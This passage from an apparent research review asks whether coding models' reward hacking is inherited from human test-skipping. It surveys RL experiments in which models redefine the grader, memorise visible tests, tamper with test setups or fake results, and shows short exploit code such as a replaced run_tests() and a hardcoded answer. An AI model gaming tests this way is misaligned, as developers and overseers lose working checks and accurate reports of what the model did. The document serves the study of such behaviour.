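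The human group is uncertain too, because a developer who pastes in a chatbot's test leaves no trace, and the researchers would count that test as human. Milanese and colleagues warn that this hidden AI use could bias the results in either direction, not just make the groups look more alike, if it is more common in some projects or kinds of work.

Even if tests written by models reliably differ from tests written by people, the difference alone isn't enough to establish its cause. Between May and July 2025, the share of Codex's pull requests that added or modified tests rose from 31% to 58%. Human code can't have changed that much in two months, so imitation alone doesn't explain the rise. But Haque and colleagues can't say whether it came from a new model, new instructions or different tasks. Similarities are no easier to explain, because an agent can see the existing tests in a repository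 and may copy their style, whatever it learned in training.

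## Reinforcement learning runs: which exploits appear, and how early

Researchers can use reinforcement learning runs to check the last two steps of the inheritance claim: that a model games tests at least occasionally before this training, and that reward then strengthens the habit.

### How rare an exploit can be and still turn up

Suppose a model produces some exploit with probability *p* in each rollout. If the rollouts are independent, the probability that the exploit appears at least once in *n* of them is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A run of 100 steps, with 256 tasks per step and 16 attempts per task, has 409,600 rollouts:

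| Base rate of the exploit | Expected number in the run | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 41 | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.1 | 98% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.4 | 34% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.04 | 4% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.004 | 0.4% |

Even a weak tendency learned from human code could therefore matter. If skipped tests in the pretraining corpus raised an exploit's base rate from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 100,000, it would go from almost never appearing in such a run to almost always appearing. At either rate, the exploit would probably not show up in a few thousand trial attempts before training.

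How training uses the reward determines whether a single appearance of an exploit has any effect. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same task. An attempt's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

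Suppose one of 16 attempts games the tests and earns a reward of 1, while the other 15 fail and earn 0. The average is 1/16 and the standard deviation is √(1/16 × 15/16), or √15/16. The successful attempt's advantage is then:

(1 − 1/16) / (√15/16) = √15 ≈ 3.9

Each failure has an advantage of about −0.26. If eight of the 16 attempts had earned the reward, each success would have had an advantage of only 1, and if all 16 had earned it, the advantage would have been zero. GRPO therefore reinforces a success most strongly when it is the only one in the group, even if the model achieved it by gaming the tests.

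One such success still changes the model only a little. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula in which each batch strengthens a behavior in proportion to its share of rollouts times its average advantage. For one exploit in a batch of 256 rollouts, that product is about 0.015. If half the attempts at every task use the exploit and the rest fail, the product is 0.5, or 33 times as large. An exploit should therefore spread slowly at first, then quickly, and then slowly again once nearly every attempt uses it. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a similar "rich-get-richer" effect.

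*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simplified simulation in which traits that accompany high reward become more common, but a trait that starts at a rate of zero, because none of the available actions displays it, cannot. Language models give almost any text some probability, so few exploits are strictly impossible, but in practice a starting rate of one in a trillion would have the same effect as zero.

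### A model that replaces its own tests

One small experiment uses Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, and problems from the programming practice site LeetCode. The prompt mentions that a function called `run_tests()` will check the solution, but doesn't show the function. If the model defines a function with the same name, its version replaces the real one. With the broken `total` function, an exploit could look like this:

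```python
def total(price, quantity):
    return price + quantity

def run_tests():
    print(total(3, 4))
```

The training program calls `run_tests()`, which prints 7 and raises no error, so the model gets the full reward.

Before training, Qwen3-4B tried to replace the test function in 0.09% of its answers. The researchers then trained it for 200 steps with 256 rollouts each. In every run, answers that passed only the model's own tests outnumbered correct ones within about 80 to 100 steps. After training, the model gamed the tests on 79% of evaluation problems, and on another 14% it solved the problem but still replaced the test function. Copies of the model trained without the loophole almost never gamed the tests.

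At a rate of 0.09%, the model would try the exploit about once every four or five steps, or 18 times by step 80, even if training had not yet made the exploit more common, so it didn't need luck to discover it.

Developers have little reason to replace a hidden grader, so the exploit as a whole has no obvious human counterpart, but parts of it do. Programmers often put a small test function in the same file as their code. Some of the model's replacement tests printed results without checking them, like the Android test that printed a list of categories. Others checked only the simplest cases, or used expected values that matched the model's own wrong output. The model may first have written a `run_tests()` function out of a habit of including tests, and been rewarded because the tests were weak. In that case, it would have learned these parts of the exploit from human code, but not any tendency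 to evade tests.

Two other models behaved in a way that fits this explanation. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B the same kind of opportunity, without telling them to use it. Training went through three phases:

1. For about the first ten steps, many answers replaced the test function, but with real assertions that the model's own solution failed.
2. Until about step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success.
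3. They then went back to replacing the tests, but with versions that only printed something and always passed.

This pattern appeared in all five repetitions with each model. The early replacements look more like ordinary test-writing than cheating, since a model trying to cheat would be unlikely to write tests that it fails. The version that always passed became dominant only after reward had begun to shape the models' answers, which fits trial and error better than copying.

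Wu and Tang also found that the models hacked sooner when honest solutions earned less reward. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept producing honest solutions and never entered the third phase, though Llama still did. The researchers also limited how many correct answers could influence each update, and both models entered the third phase earlier when that limit was lower.

Removing successful exploits from training doesn't entirely prevent test gaming. In the Qwen3-4B experiment, the researchers excluded every answer that gamed the tests from the updates. The model still replaced the test function more and more often, and it gamed 0.9% of the evaluation problems. This is probably because some correct answers also replaced the function, so rewarding them reinforced that behaviour too.

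### Runs where hacking barely appeared

EleutherAI, a research group that builds and studies open models, had much more trouble getting models to hack. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind has its own vulnerable checking program, and a secure checker tests whether the solution really works. Every problem description contains a hint about the exploit.

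Despite the hints, Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly or not at all, unless the researchers told them to look for exploits. Even the small increase in measured hacking was an overstatement, because many of the solutions counted as hacks were honest attempts with errors that the weak checks had missed.

The tasks probably explain much of the difference from the LeetCode experiment. On LeetCode, one trick worked on every problem, so each success made the model more likely to succeed on the next. In EleutherAI's collection, a trick that fooled one checking program usually failed on the others. The researchers suspected that Qwen3 models don't easily carry a tendency to hack from one kind of problem to another.

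To check this, they trained models directly on examples of 13 kinds of exploit, much as the demonstrations in *Countdown-Code* taught cheating, and tested them on the other 13. When asked to find exploits, Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B each succeeded on about 35% of the problems. Without being asked, GPT-OSS still used exploits about 25% of the time and Qwen3 less than 5%, so two models that are equally able to hack can differ greatly in how often they do it.

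Training mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked. But both models found an exploit called "mock functionality replacement" only after training on other exploits. Although human code is full of mocks, learning from it apparently wasn't enough to teach the models this use of them.

In later work, EleutherAI tried to estimate the rate of exploits too rare to count. The researchers gave a model the opening words of reasoning that leads toward an exploit, then measured how often the model followed through. They also calculated how likely the model was to write those words unprompted. If the model has a 1 in 1 million chance of writing the opening, and half of the continuations end in an exploit, that route adds 1 in 2 million to the base rate.

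The estimates were far too low. For a version of GPT-OSS 20B that had barely begun training on exploits, the method gave a rate of 3 in a billion. Direct counting gave about 3 in 10,000, roughly 100,000 times higher, although that figure was based on only two exploits.

Of the 56 exploits the researchers found at a slightly later stage, 62.5% came with no words such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass" in the reasoning. In these cases the models had reasoned normally and happened to write code that the checker wrongly accepted, whereas the researchers had assumed that a model would first reason about cheating. By a still later stage, when exploits were common, only 16.7% lacked such words in the reasoning.

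This makes the third link hard to test. A base rate includes both accidental and deliberate exploits, and reward strengthens both. A sample can also miss rare exploits. The researchers saw no early examples of four complicated exploits in about 4,000 attempts, but the true rate could still be up to 0.08%, almost the rate at which Qwen3-4B first tried to replace its tests. Their model learned from examples of exploits, not from reward, so the study doesn't show how quickly reinforcement learning would have made the exploits common.

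### Why the starting rate is a poor forecast

If exploits start from a model's existing habits, exploits that are already common should take over sooner than rare ones. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) tests this with a secret reward for using a particular word in a story about an ancient forest. "Midnight" appeared in 1.56% of the model's stories before training and reached half of them after 18 steps. "Copper" started at 0.31% and took 45 steps to reach half. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and was still just short of half after 100 steps.

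Prime Intellect concludes that no base rate is low enough to be safe, but even the rarest word it tested, "Tuesday", would have appeared about once every five steps from the start, at 128 stories per step. That base rate is about 160 times the 1 in 100,000 used in the earlier calculation, and the task did not involve code.

The growth did follow the expected curve. In separate runs that rewarded the word "silver", the pressure to use the word was greatest when it appeared in roughly a third to just over half of the responses. "Silver" also spread faster when the main task was nearly impossible, reaching half of the responses after 38 steps, compared with 77 when the model could improve at the task gradually.

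Results from coding runs are less consistent. *SimHack* covers 325 runs on LeetCode problems, with two sizes of Qwen3 and more than 19 million rollouts. Some models that hacked more often at the start took longer to reach a 50% hacking rate. Repeated runs with the same settings also reached that rate at different times.

The training settings strongly affected how early hacking appeared. Making more attempts at each problem made it appear earlier, since a rare exploit had more chances to occur. Starting with easy problems also made it appear earlier in many cases, perhaps because honest attempts at the hard problems at the end earned few rewards to compete with those from the exploit. The researchers used their simulator to choose four better problem orderings, which nearly doubled the average time before hacking took over.

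In one set of runs, the prompt asked for the simplest code that would pass a few visible examples. Many early answers were honest attempts that happened to pass those examples but failed the hidden tests. Others simply memorized the examples, as in this version of `total`:

```python
def total(price, quantity):
    if price == 3 and quantity == 4:
        return 12
    return 0
```

Memorized answers were much rarer at first but came to dominate, because a memorized answer passes every time, while a faulty general solution passes only by luck. For the same reason, the corpus counts may not predict which exploits a model ends up using. An exploit that is common in human code may fade during training if it rarely earns reward, and a rare one may take over if it always does.

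### Which exploits earn the reward

*The Verification Horizon*, a paper by the Qwen Team, reports how often an automated reviewer flagged several kinds of behavior during training on tasks built from real pull requests, and how often the flagged rollouts passed the tests.

| Behavior | Share of rollouts | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| All rollouts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
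| Searching repository history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Writing the patch around the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tampering with the testing setup | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Tampering with expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Retrieving the finished solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Tampering with tests is the behavior most like developers' test-weakening changes, and rollouts that did it passed less often than average. Rollouts that retrieved the solution passed most often. If reward depended only on these pass rates, training would discourage test tampering and encourage copying the answer.

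But the averages mix easy and hard tasks, while GRPO compares attempts at the same task. Suppose a model working honestly passes 90% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and tampers only on hard tasks, where tampering passes 40% of the time. Tampering then looks worse than honest work overall, but it succeeds four times as often on the hard tasks, so training would reinforce it. The Qwen Team doesn't report pass rates within tasks, so we can't rule this out from the table.

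The team also trained models with and without a monitor that lowered the reward for suspicious shortcuts. On three coding benchmarks, the share of attempts that both passed the tests and used a flagged shortcut was 28.6% without the monitor and 0.6% with it. The share of clean solutions rose from 40.2% to 60.5% with the monitor.

Gui found that recent models search for finished solutions even when none is available. He gave them 20 hard tasks from Linux and two other large projects, after removing later commits from the history and blocking the network. Nearly every model still looked for the fix at least once. They usually tried to solve the task first and searched the history after getting stuck, and some then searched the rest of the disk. The models may have learned to do this in settings where such searches worked, but Gui didn't train any models, so his results don't show where the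 behavior came from.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* suggests that reward can change the mix of exploits as well as their rate, which was higher in R1-Zero than in DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3's few exploits mainly used answers from files left near the task, while R1-Zero more often faked the results of skipped steps or tampered with the evaluation. In one case, R1-Zero read the script that checked its work, invented plausible scores for a machine-learning model, and submitted them with an empty model file.

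A change in the kind of exploit would suggest that training did more than strengthen existing habits. But V3's rate of 0.6% probably rests on one or two cases, too few to show which exploits it usually uses. The benchmark also reports V3 rates of 0.4% to 0.8% for each of four task groups, which doesn't fit the stated sample, because each group has ten tasks of six steps and a single exploit would be 1.7%. The two models differ in all of their later training, so the author treats the comparison as observational.

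### How the exploits compare with human habits

| Exploit in models | Closest human habit | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Changing expected results | Updating a test after the code changes | Often the same edit, for a different reason |
| Turning off or altering the testing setup | Skipping tests, or letting a CI job fail | Developers often give a reason |
| Memorizing visible examples | Writing code to satisfy a known test | Developers usually need the code to work on other inputs |
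| Redefining the grader | Writing a weak test in the same file | Developers have no hidden grader to replace |
| Retrieving the finished fix | Copying a fix from a newer version | For a new bug, no finished fix exists yet |

The exploits in the first two rows are the best candidates for inheritance from human code, and OpenAI reported in March 2025 that a model in one of its training runs had learned to skip evaluating its tests. The exploits in the last two rows depend on features of the training environment that developers rarely encounter. Models learned or used these with few human examples to copy, so trial and error can probably produce some test gaming without inheritance.

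The environment also determines which exploits researchers can see. The LeetCode runs contain no test file to edit and give no reward for adding a skip marker, so even a model that had learned from developers to skip every failing test could not benefit from it. The absence of skips in those runs is therefore not evidence against the inheritance claim. In a better experiment, the model could edit a normal test suite, skipped tests would count as passing, and researchers would count skips from the first step.

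### Varied training and general reward-seeking

Large companies train on many kinds of task, and an exploit that works on one may be useless on another. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes models more likely to develop general reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader rewards and then doing it.

Suppose a run contains 1,000 environments, each with a different weakness. Reward can strengthen a habit of looking for weaknesses in every environment, but it strengthens a trick for one particular weakness in only one of them. In the toy model behind the hypothesis, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it was very unlikely at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers could use it to help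 test such arguments.

A reward-seeking model might skip a test only because skipping satisfies the environment's grader. It could still have learned from human code that skip markers exist and what they do. Removing developers' evasive skips from the corpus would then make little difference, because the model could learn the same facts from documentation and legitimate skips.

Models may also develop the skills needed for an exploit during training. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) describes models that, before any hacking is visible, learn to judge whether an answer is correct and to predict whether an imperfect grader will accept it. A base rate measured before training would miss an ability the model had not yet learned.

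The evidence for general reward-seeking is mixed. Experiments by Apollo Research and OpenAI indicate that reinforcement learning can increase it during training. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) failed to replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The difference could come from the models' training tasks or the amount of training, so general reward-seeking may explain test gaming in some models but not others.

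## Experiments that change the training data before reinforcement learning

Several teams have changed the data that models train on before reinforcement learning and compared the results, because reinforcement learning runs alone can't show where test gaming came from. Most of these teams used data in which AI systems cheat.

### Demonstrations of cheating

The clearest result comes from a small arithmetic game. Khalifa gave models two files that look roughly like this:

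```python
# solution.py
numbers = [3, 4, 5]
target = 17
expr = None

# test.py
def verify():
    return eval(expr) == target and uses_each_once(expr, numbers)
```

The model is supposed to replace `None` with an expression such as `"3 * 4 + 5"`. It can cheat by making `verify` always return `True`, or by changing the target to 12 and writing `"3 + 4 + 5"`. The reward depends only on `verify`, but the researchers could easily check whether the model had solved the original problem.

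To prepare models for the game, the researchers used OpenAI's o4-mini to write worked examples and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, passed by cheating, which o4-mini sometimes did when it couldn't find a solution.

Eight models first went through reinforcement learning without seeing the examples. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat anyway, and the other six improved at the game. When the researchers fine-tuned those six on the examples before reinforcement learning, the results varied:

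- Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached cheating rates of 80% to 90% during training.
- Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.
- Llama-3.1-8B almost never cheated.

The researchers also removed the cheating examples, which numbered fewer than 200, and repeated the whole procedure with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its cheating rate stayed near zero, compared with 96% in the final evaluation of the version trained on those examples.

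The proportion of cheating examples may matter more than the number. In a second experiment, each model was trained on only 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheating. Llama-3.2-3B ended up cheating about 80% of the time at all three levels. The 5% version contained 100 cheating examples, about half as many as the larger dataset, after which the same model had cheated less than 20% of the time. The larger dataset also contained far more honest examples, which may have made honest solutions more competitive.

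The cheating carried over to HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The Instruct model's increase is better evidence of the examples' effect, because the Coder model had learned to cheat in the arithmetic game without them. On HumanEval the models mostly copied expected answers into their code, so they had learned something broader than how to rewrite `verify`.

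These examples match the inheritance claim in one important way, since o4-mini weakened a test after failing to solve the problem. But an AI system wrote them, in the same format and on the same task as the reinforcement learning that followed. A developer's skipped test is much less similar to that reinforcement learning, and the model sees it much earlier in training.

### Honest answers that dwell on the tests

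A model may learn to cheat without seeing any successful cheating. In another experiment, researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each included an incorrect test, with a prompt urging it to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases. It wrote special cases in 28% of its answers. The researchers kept only the honest answers, removed that instruction from the prompt, and fine-tuned the model on the resulting examples. The fine-tuned model cheated more often than the original on new problems of the same kind.

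The reasoning before each answer probably caused this. Half of the examples mentioned the tests, and about a third included a stated intention to pass them. When the researchers left the original prompt in the training data, fine-tuning on honest answers reduced cheating, as one would expect.

The same examples made GPT-4o cheat more but made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which already cheated often, cheat less. The dataset was small, and the researchers did not try training on the answers without the reasoning, which would have been a good test of their explanation. They also did not follow the fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

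If the explanation is right, legitimate human examples could also contribute to test gaming. A model could learn to focus on passing tests from a pull request with a long discussion of how to make the build pass, even if it ends with a proper fix.

### Documents that describe exploits

Some researchers have trained models on text that discusses cheating but doesn't demonstrate it. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) generated one set of documents in which Anthropic's Claude models often hack their reward and another in which they never do. They then continued the pretraining of several models on one set or the other.

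| How often the model hacked | No documents | "Claude hacks" | "Claude never hacks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| General tasks, largest model | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| General tasks, Haiku model | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Trying to overwrite a test, Haiku model | 0.02% | 0.09% | 0.01% |

One of the general tasks was to write a positive review of a phone, which a model could hack by hiding the phone's faults. The last row shows results on Python problems after brief training on how to format answers.

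The effect on test gaming looks tiny, but Qwen3-4B tried to replace its tests at the same 0.09% rate before reinforcement learning made that exploit dominant. Later, more realistic training reduced test overwriting to about zero, but some effects on subtler behavior survived, such as giving users answers that suited their politics.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained models to be helpful, which left almost no sign of reward-seeking, and then rewarded them for hacking in a simple environment. All the models hacked more, but those trained on the "Claude hacks" documents also reasoned about reward much more often. Earlier training documents can therefore affect the outcome of reinforcement learning even after their effect seems to have disappeared. The researchers consider the volume of these documents, about 150 million tokens, a key limitation.

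Later in 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used a setup closer to ordinary training. They continued a model's pretraining on a mix that included documents about specific exploits, then trained it in coding environments the company actually used. The model learned the exploits even when the documents made up only 1% of the mix. But models also learned to hack when the researchers left out the documents and described the exploits in the prompt, so the documents may have mattered mainly as information about what would work.

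A study at Meta has more informative controls. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four open models in stages:

1. The models read about 47,000 generated documents about three exploits: ending the test run early with a success code, returning an always-equal object, and changing pytest's configuration so that failures appear as passes.
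2. They learned to follow instructions from 50,000 conversations, after the researchers had filtered out any that mentioned the exploits.
3. They went through 500 steps of reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, with a prompt that did not mention hacking.

All four learned to hack. For two of them, the researchers also trained one version without the documents and another without the reinforcement learning, and both versions rarely passed even the easily fooled tests. Without the documents, the models evidently did not find these exploits often enough during reinforcement learning for them to become common. Training on the documents alone was not enough either.

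The documents described each exploit as misaligned behavior, but the models learned from them anyway. The documents also did not determine which exploit became most common. Two models mostly ended the test run early, and another mostly used the pytest configuration. Both Qwen models also memorized test answers, which was not one of the three exploits.

In a replication with about 70,000 documents, two Olmo models learned to hack, but two GPT-OSS models did not. Before reinforcement learning, the documents taught the models about the exploits but mostly didn't make the models more likely to use them unless the prompt encouraged it.

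### What documents fail to change

Models that learn to reward hack can also start behaving badly elsewhere, for example by deceiving users. A prompt telling the model that hacking is acceptable during training can prevent this. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether training on documents in advance could do the same. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text.

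The model seemed convinced, describing hacking favorably and defending that view when challenged. The researchers then trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. In nearly every run, the model was hacking within 10 to 15 steps, sooner than without the documents. But the resulting models misbehaved more in other situations, with average misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to hack without the documents.

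Another set of documents, which linked reward hacking to judging actions by their consequences, worked as intended. The model did not already make this connection, and models trained on the documents judged actions by their consequences more often after they learned to hack. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association more easily than they can override an old one.

The faster start is the more relevant result for the inheritance claim. It shows that training on documents before reinforcement learning can make hacking start sooner, even when the prompt already describes the exploits, as it did here. But the documents contained both facts about hacking and approval of it, so we can't tell from this experiment which one mattered.

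### Changing ordinary human code

These experiments all use text by or about AI systems, which may influence models in ways that human code does not. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding documents about misaligned AI to a model's training data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 51%, and that adding documents about well-behaved AI cut it to 9%. A model may take such documents as a guide to how it should behave, but a commit in which a developer skips a test contains no such guide, and the skip is usually legitimate.

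Experiments on ordinary human code have been simpler. Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Quality In, Quality Out*, fine-tuned a small DeepSeek-Coder model on 4.4 million Python functions from The Stack. A code checker had found security, maintenance or other problems in 4.98% of them. The researchers removed those functions, along with some that contained syntax errors, and fine-tuned a second copy on the rest. Each copy then wrote the same 551,641 functions:

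| | All functions | Cleaned functions |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed functions written | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Functions with syntax errors | 7.13% | 6.68% |
| HumanEval problems solved | 51% | 50% |

Removing the flawed examples cut flawed output by nearly two-thirds without a significant change in the model's ability to solve problems. This is good evidence that models learn bad practices from human code. The remaining flaws could come from DeepSeek-Coder's original pretraining, which the researchers could not change.

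Some flaws had another source. The first copy often wrote `if` statements whose two branches did the same thing, although such statements were rare in the human code. *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a review of research on flawed code from models, warns that prompts, model design and later training also affect what models write.

Improta and colleagues excluded every function with "test" in its name, so their result doesn't cover tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied human-written tests in *Less Is More*. They filtered two large Java datasets that pair methods with tests, and judged 43.5% of one and 29.7% of the other to be noise. Four models fine-tuned on the filtered data wrote tests that covered an average of 67% more branches for the first dataset and 39% more for the second. The tests also found 21% more bugs.

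This shows that the quality of human tests affects the tests a model writes. But most of the noise in the first dataset was unnecessary annotations on the methods, and most of the noise in the second was syntax errors. The filter also removed tests expected to cover little code, but it had no category for skipped tests or heavy mocking.

In *Clean Code, Better Models*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rewrote smelly code instead of removing it. Two models fine-tuned on the cleaned code produced about 80% fewer code smells than the original models. The original models had no such fine-tuning, so some of the improvement could come from the extra training itself.

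These three experiments support the idea that models learn the flaws in human code, but not that reward would turn those flaws into test gaming, because none of them showed a model a failing test or used reinforcement learning.

### Pretraining habits under reinforcement learning

Experiments in mathematics have covered both pretraining and reinforcement learning. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models from scratch so that the researchers would know everything the models had seen. The pretraining data included several sets of solved problems, some with solutions written as code and others in ordinary English. Each set had a recognizable format, so the researchers could track which one a model was following.

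During reinforcement learning, the models quickly came to use one format for nearly all their answers, and it wasn't always the one they had used most at the start. One model began with 62% of its answers in a format called OpenMathInstruct1 and 28% in another called TinyGSM, but soon used TinyGSM almost exclusively.

The researchers then doubled the OpenMathInstruct1 examples in pretraining. The new model started with a similar mix of answers, and its TinyGSM answers were more accurate at first. Reinforcement learning still pushed it toward OpenMathInstruct1-style answers, and its overall accuracy fell. A change in pretraining data can therefore alter the outcome of reinforcement learning without much change in the model's initial mix of answers.

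*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports a similar divergence in test gaming between two models that had learned different kinds of rules for how to behave. Both rarely hacked on coding problems with impossible tests at first, but after the same training that rewarded hacking, one hacked 52% of the time and the other 13%. The difference came from their earlier character training, which was unrelated to skipped tests.

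*Echo Chamber* provides the best experimental support for the inheritance claim because it shows reinforcement learning strengthening patterns that the researchers had put into the pretraining data. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites related evidence that a base model, given enough attempts at each problem, often matches its reinforcement-trained version, which suggests that reinforcement learning mainly made existing abilities more reliable.

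*Select and Improve* (2026) suggests a reason. In its experiments, reinforcement learning matched each kind of problem with the reasoning pattern that worked best on it, so a pattern became common if the training problems favored it. Skipping tests would presumably become common under the same condition. However, both sets of experiments concerned legitimate ways to solve problems, and a corpus may contain far fewer examples of evasive skips than of a common solution format.

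### An experiment that could settle the question

No published experiment seems to have varied the amount of test-weakening human code and then applied reinforcement learning. The Java histories could provide good training data for one, because developers often disabled a failing test in one commit, then repaired the code and restored the test in a later one. Researchers could collect many such pairs and, for the same failures, train some models on the commits that disable the tests and others on the commits that repair the code and restore the tests.

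Repositories rarely include the failure itself, so the researchers would first have to rerun the tests and add the error messages to the training data. They would then pretrain one model for each of these datasets:

| Dataset | Contents |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | An ordinary code corpus |
| Removed | The same corpus without cases of developers weakening a test because it failed, but with documentation and other skips left in |
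| Skip only | The ordinary corpus, plus commits that disable failing tests |
| Repair only | The ordinary corpus, plus the later commits that fix those failures |
| Skip and repair | The ordinary corpus, plus both commits in order |
| Platform skips | The ordinary corpus, plus skips for tests that cannot run on some systems |

The researchers would replace whatever they removed with ordinary test code, and each addition would be the same size. All six models would need similar coding ability, because Wu and Tang found that models hack sooner when honest solutions earn less reward. The researchers would exclude text about AI systems cheating from every dataset. If they used worked examples before reinforcement learning, they would check each one with hidden tests, since a couple of hundred bad examples could overwhelm the effect of the human code.

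In reinforcement learning, each model would get a bug report, the code and an editable test suite. The reward would depend only on whether pytest reported a failure, so a model could earn it by skipping the failing tests. A hidden copy of the original tests would show whether the model had fixed the bug, without affecting the reward. The environment would also allow exploits that developers rarely use, such as objects that compare equal to everything.

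The main measure would be the training step at which half of the passing attempts game the tests. The final rate of gaming might not show a difference, because Jose and Stastny's models reached nearly 100% with or without the documents. The researchers would also record which exploits appeared first and how often each model weakened a failing test before training.

Base rates would need many attempts. To distinguish rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ with an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level, each model would need about this many:

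*n* = 7.84 (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For rates of 0.02% and 0.09%, like those in the Anthropic documents study, that is about 17,600 attempts per model.

Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Comparison | Models inherit the habit | Knowing about skip markers is enough | Trial and error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed vs. unchanged | Skipping starts later | Little difference | Little difference |
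| Skip only vs. repair only | Skipping starts earlier | Perhaps slightly earlier | Little difference |
| Skip only vs. platform skips | Skipping starts earlier | Little difference | Little difference |
| Always-equal objects | Similar in all models | Similar in all models | Similar in all models |

The last row is a check on the others. If always-equal objects also appeared sooner in the skip-only model, the added data might have made the model worse at honest work or more inclined to cheat in general. The researchers could test for general reward-seeking by blocking skips after training and seeing whether the models quickly switched to another exploit.

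The skip-and-repair model would test whether including the later bug fix in the training data matters. If this model gamed tests as early as the skip-only model, training on examples of developers returning to fix the bug would have given little protection.

The removed dataset is the most important one for testing whether human code causes test gaming in existing models. If adding skips sped up test gaming but removing them made no difference, human code would be able to cause test gaming, but the amount of skipping in an ordinary corpus would not be an important cause. The experiments with documents can't make this distinction because they mostly add unusual material. Finding no effect from removal would not be conclusive, however, because an imperfect filter would leave some evasive skips in the "removed" data.

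Each model would need several reinforcement learning runs, because identical settings can give different results. With three runs per model, even if every run of one model gamed tests more than every run of the other, a separation that complete would have a 10% chance of arising by luck under a standard permutation test. With five runs per model, the chance falls to 0.8%. Ideally the researchers would repeat the pretraining too, but that would be much more expensive.

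A version that needs less compute could start from an open model such as Olmo 3 and continue its pretraining on the added commits. It could not test the effect of removing the human examples, because the model would already have seen them. Training small models from scratch would avoid that problem, but the results might not apply to larger ones. In *Echo Chamber*, models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters ended up using different formats after training on the same data.

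## Can models tell a legitimate skip from an evasive one?

A model that games tests may have misinterpreted why developers skipped theirs. Or it may identify a change as evasive and make it anyway, because training has rewarded similar changes. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers have to measure both whether a model can identify evasive changes and whether it makes them.

### Six questions about a skip

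Whether a skip is evasive depends on its purpose, which a reviewer usually can't see. Six questions help to work it out:

1. Was the test right to fail?
2. Does the skip come with a reason, and is the reason true?
3. Has the developer told the people who rely on the test?
4. Does the developer have the authority to skip it?
5. Does the skip turn off more than it needs to?
6. Will anyone undo it?

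Here are four skips to try them on:

```python
# platform
@pytest.mark.skipif(sys.platform == "win32", reason="needs Unix permissions")

# flaky test with a ticket
@pytest.mark.skip(reason="times out on a busy server, issue 99")

# unfinished feature
@pytest.mark.skip(reason="discounts not written yet, issue 120")

# the day before a release
@pytest.mark.skip(reason="flaky, look at after release")
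```

Suppose the last marker is on `test_total` while the function still adds instead of multiplying, so the test fails every time.

| | Platform | Flaky test | Unfinished feature | Before a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to fail? | No, it can't work there | Unknown until someone investigates | Yes, the feature is missing | Yes |
| True reason? | Yes | Yes, if the logs show timeouts | Yes | No |
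| Disclosed? | Yes | Yes, with a ticket | Yes, with a ticket | The skip is visible but the bug isn't |
| Authority? | Any developer | The team that owns the test | The feature's developers | Whoever approves the release |
| Too wide? | No, Windows only | No, one test | No, one test | Yes, the test should run |
| Undone? | No need | When someone fixes the cause | When the feature arrives | Nobody is responsible |

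The first question alone isn't enough to tell whether a skip is evasive. The test for discounts is also right to fail, but skipping it hides nothing. The skip before the release is evasive because its stated reason is false and hides a bug. If the developer had written "adds instead of multiplying, bug 99" and the release manager had agreed, the skip would be open, though it might still be unwise.

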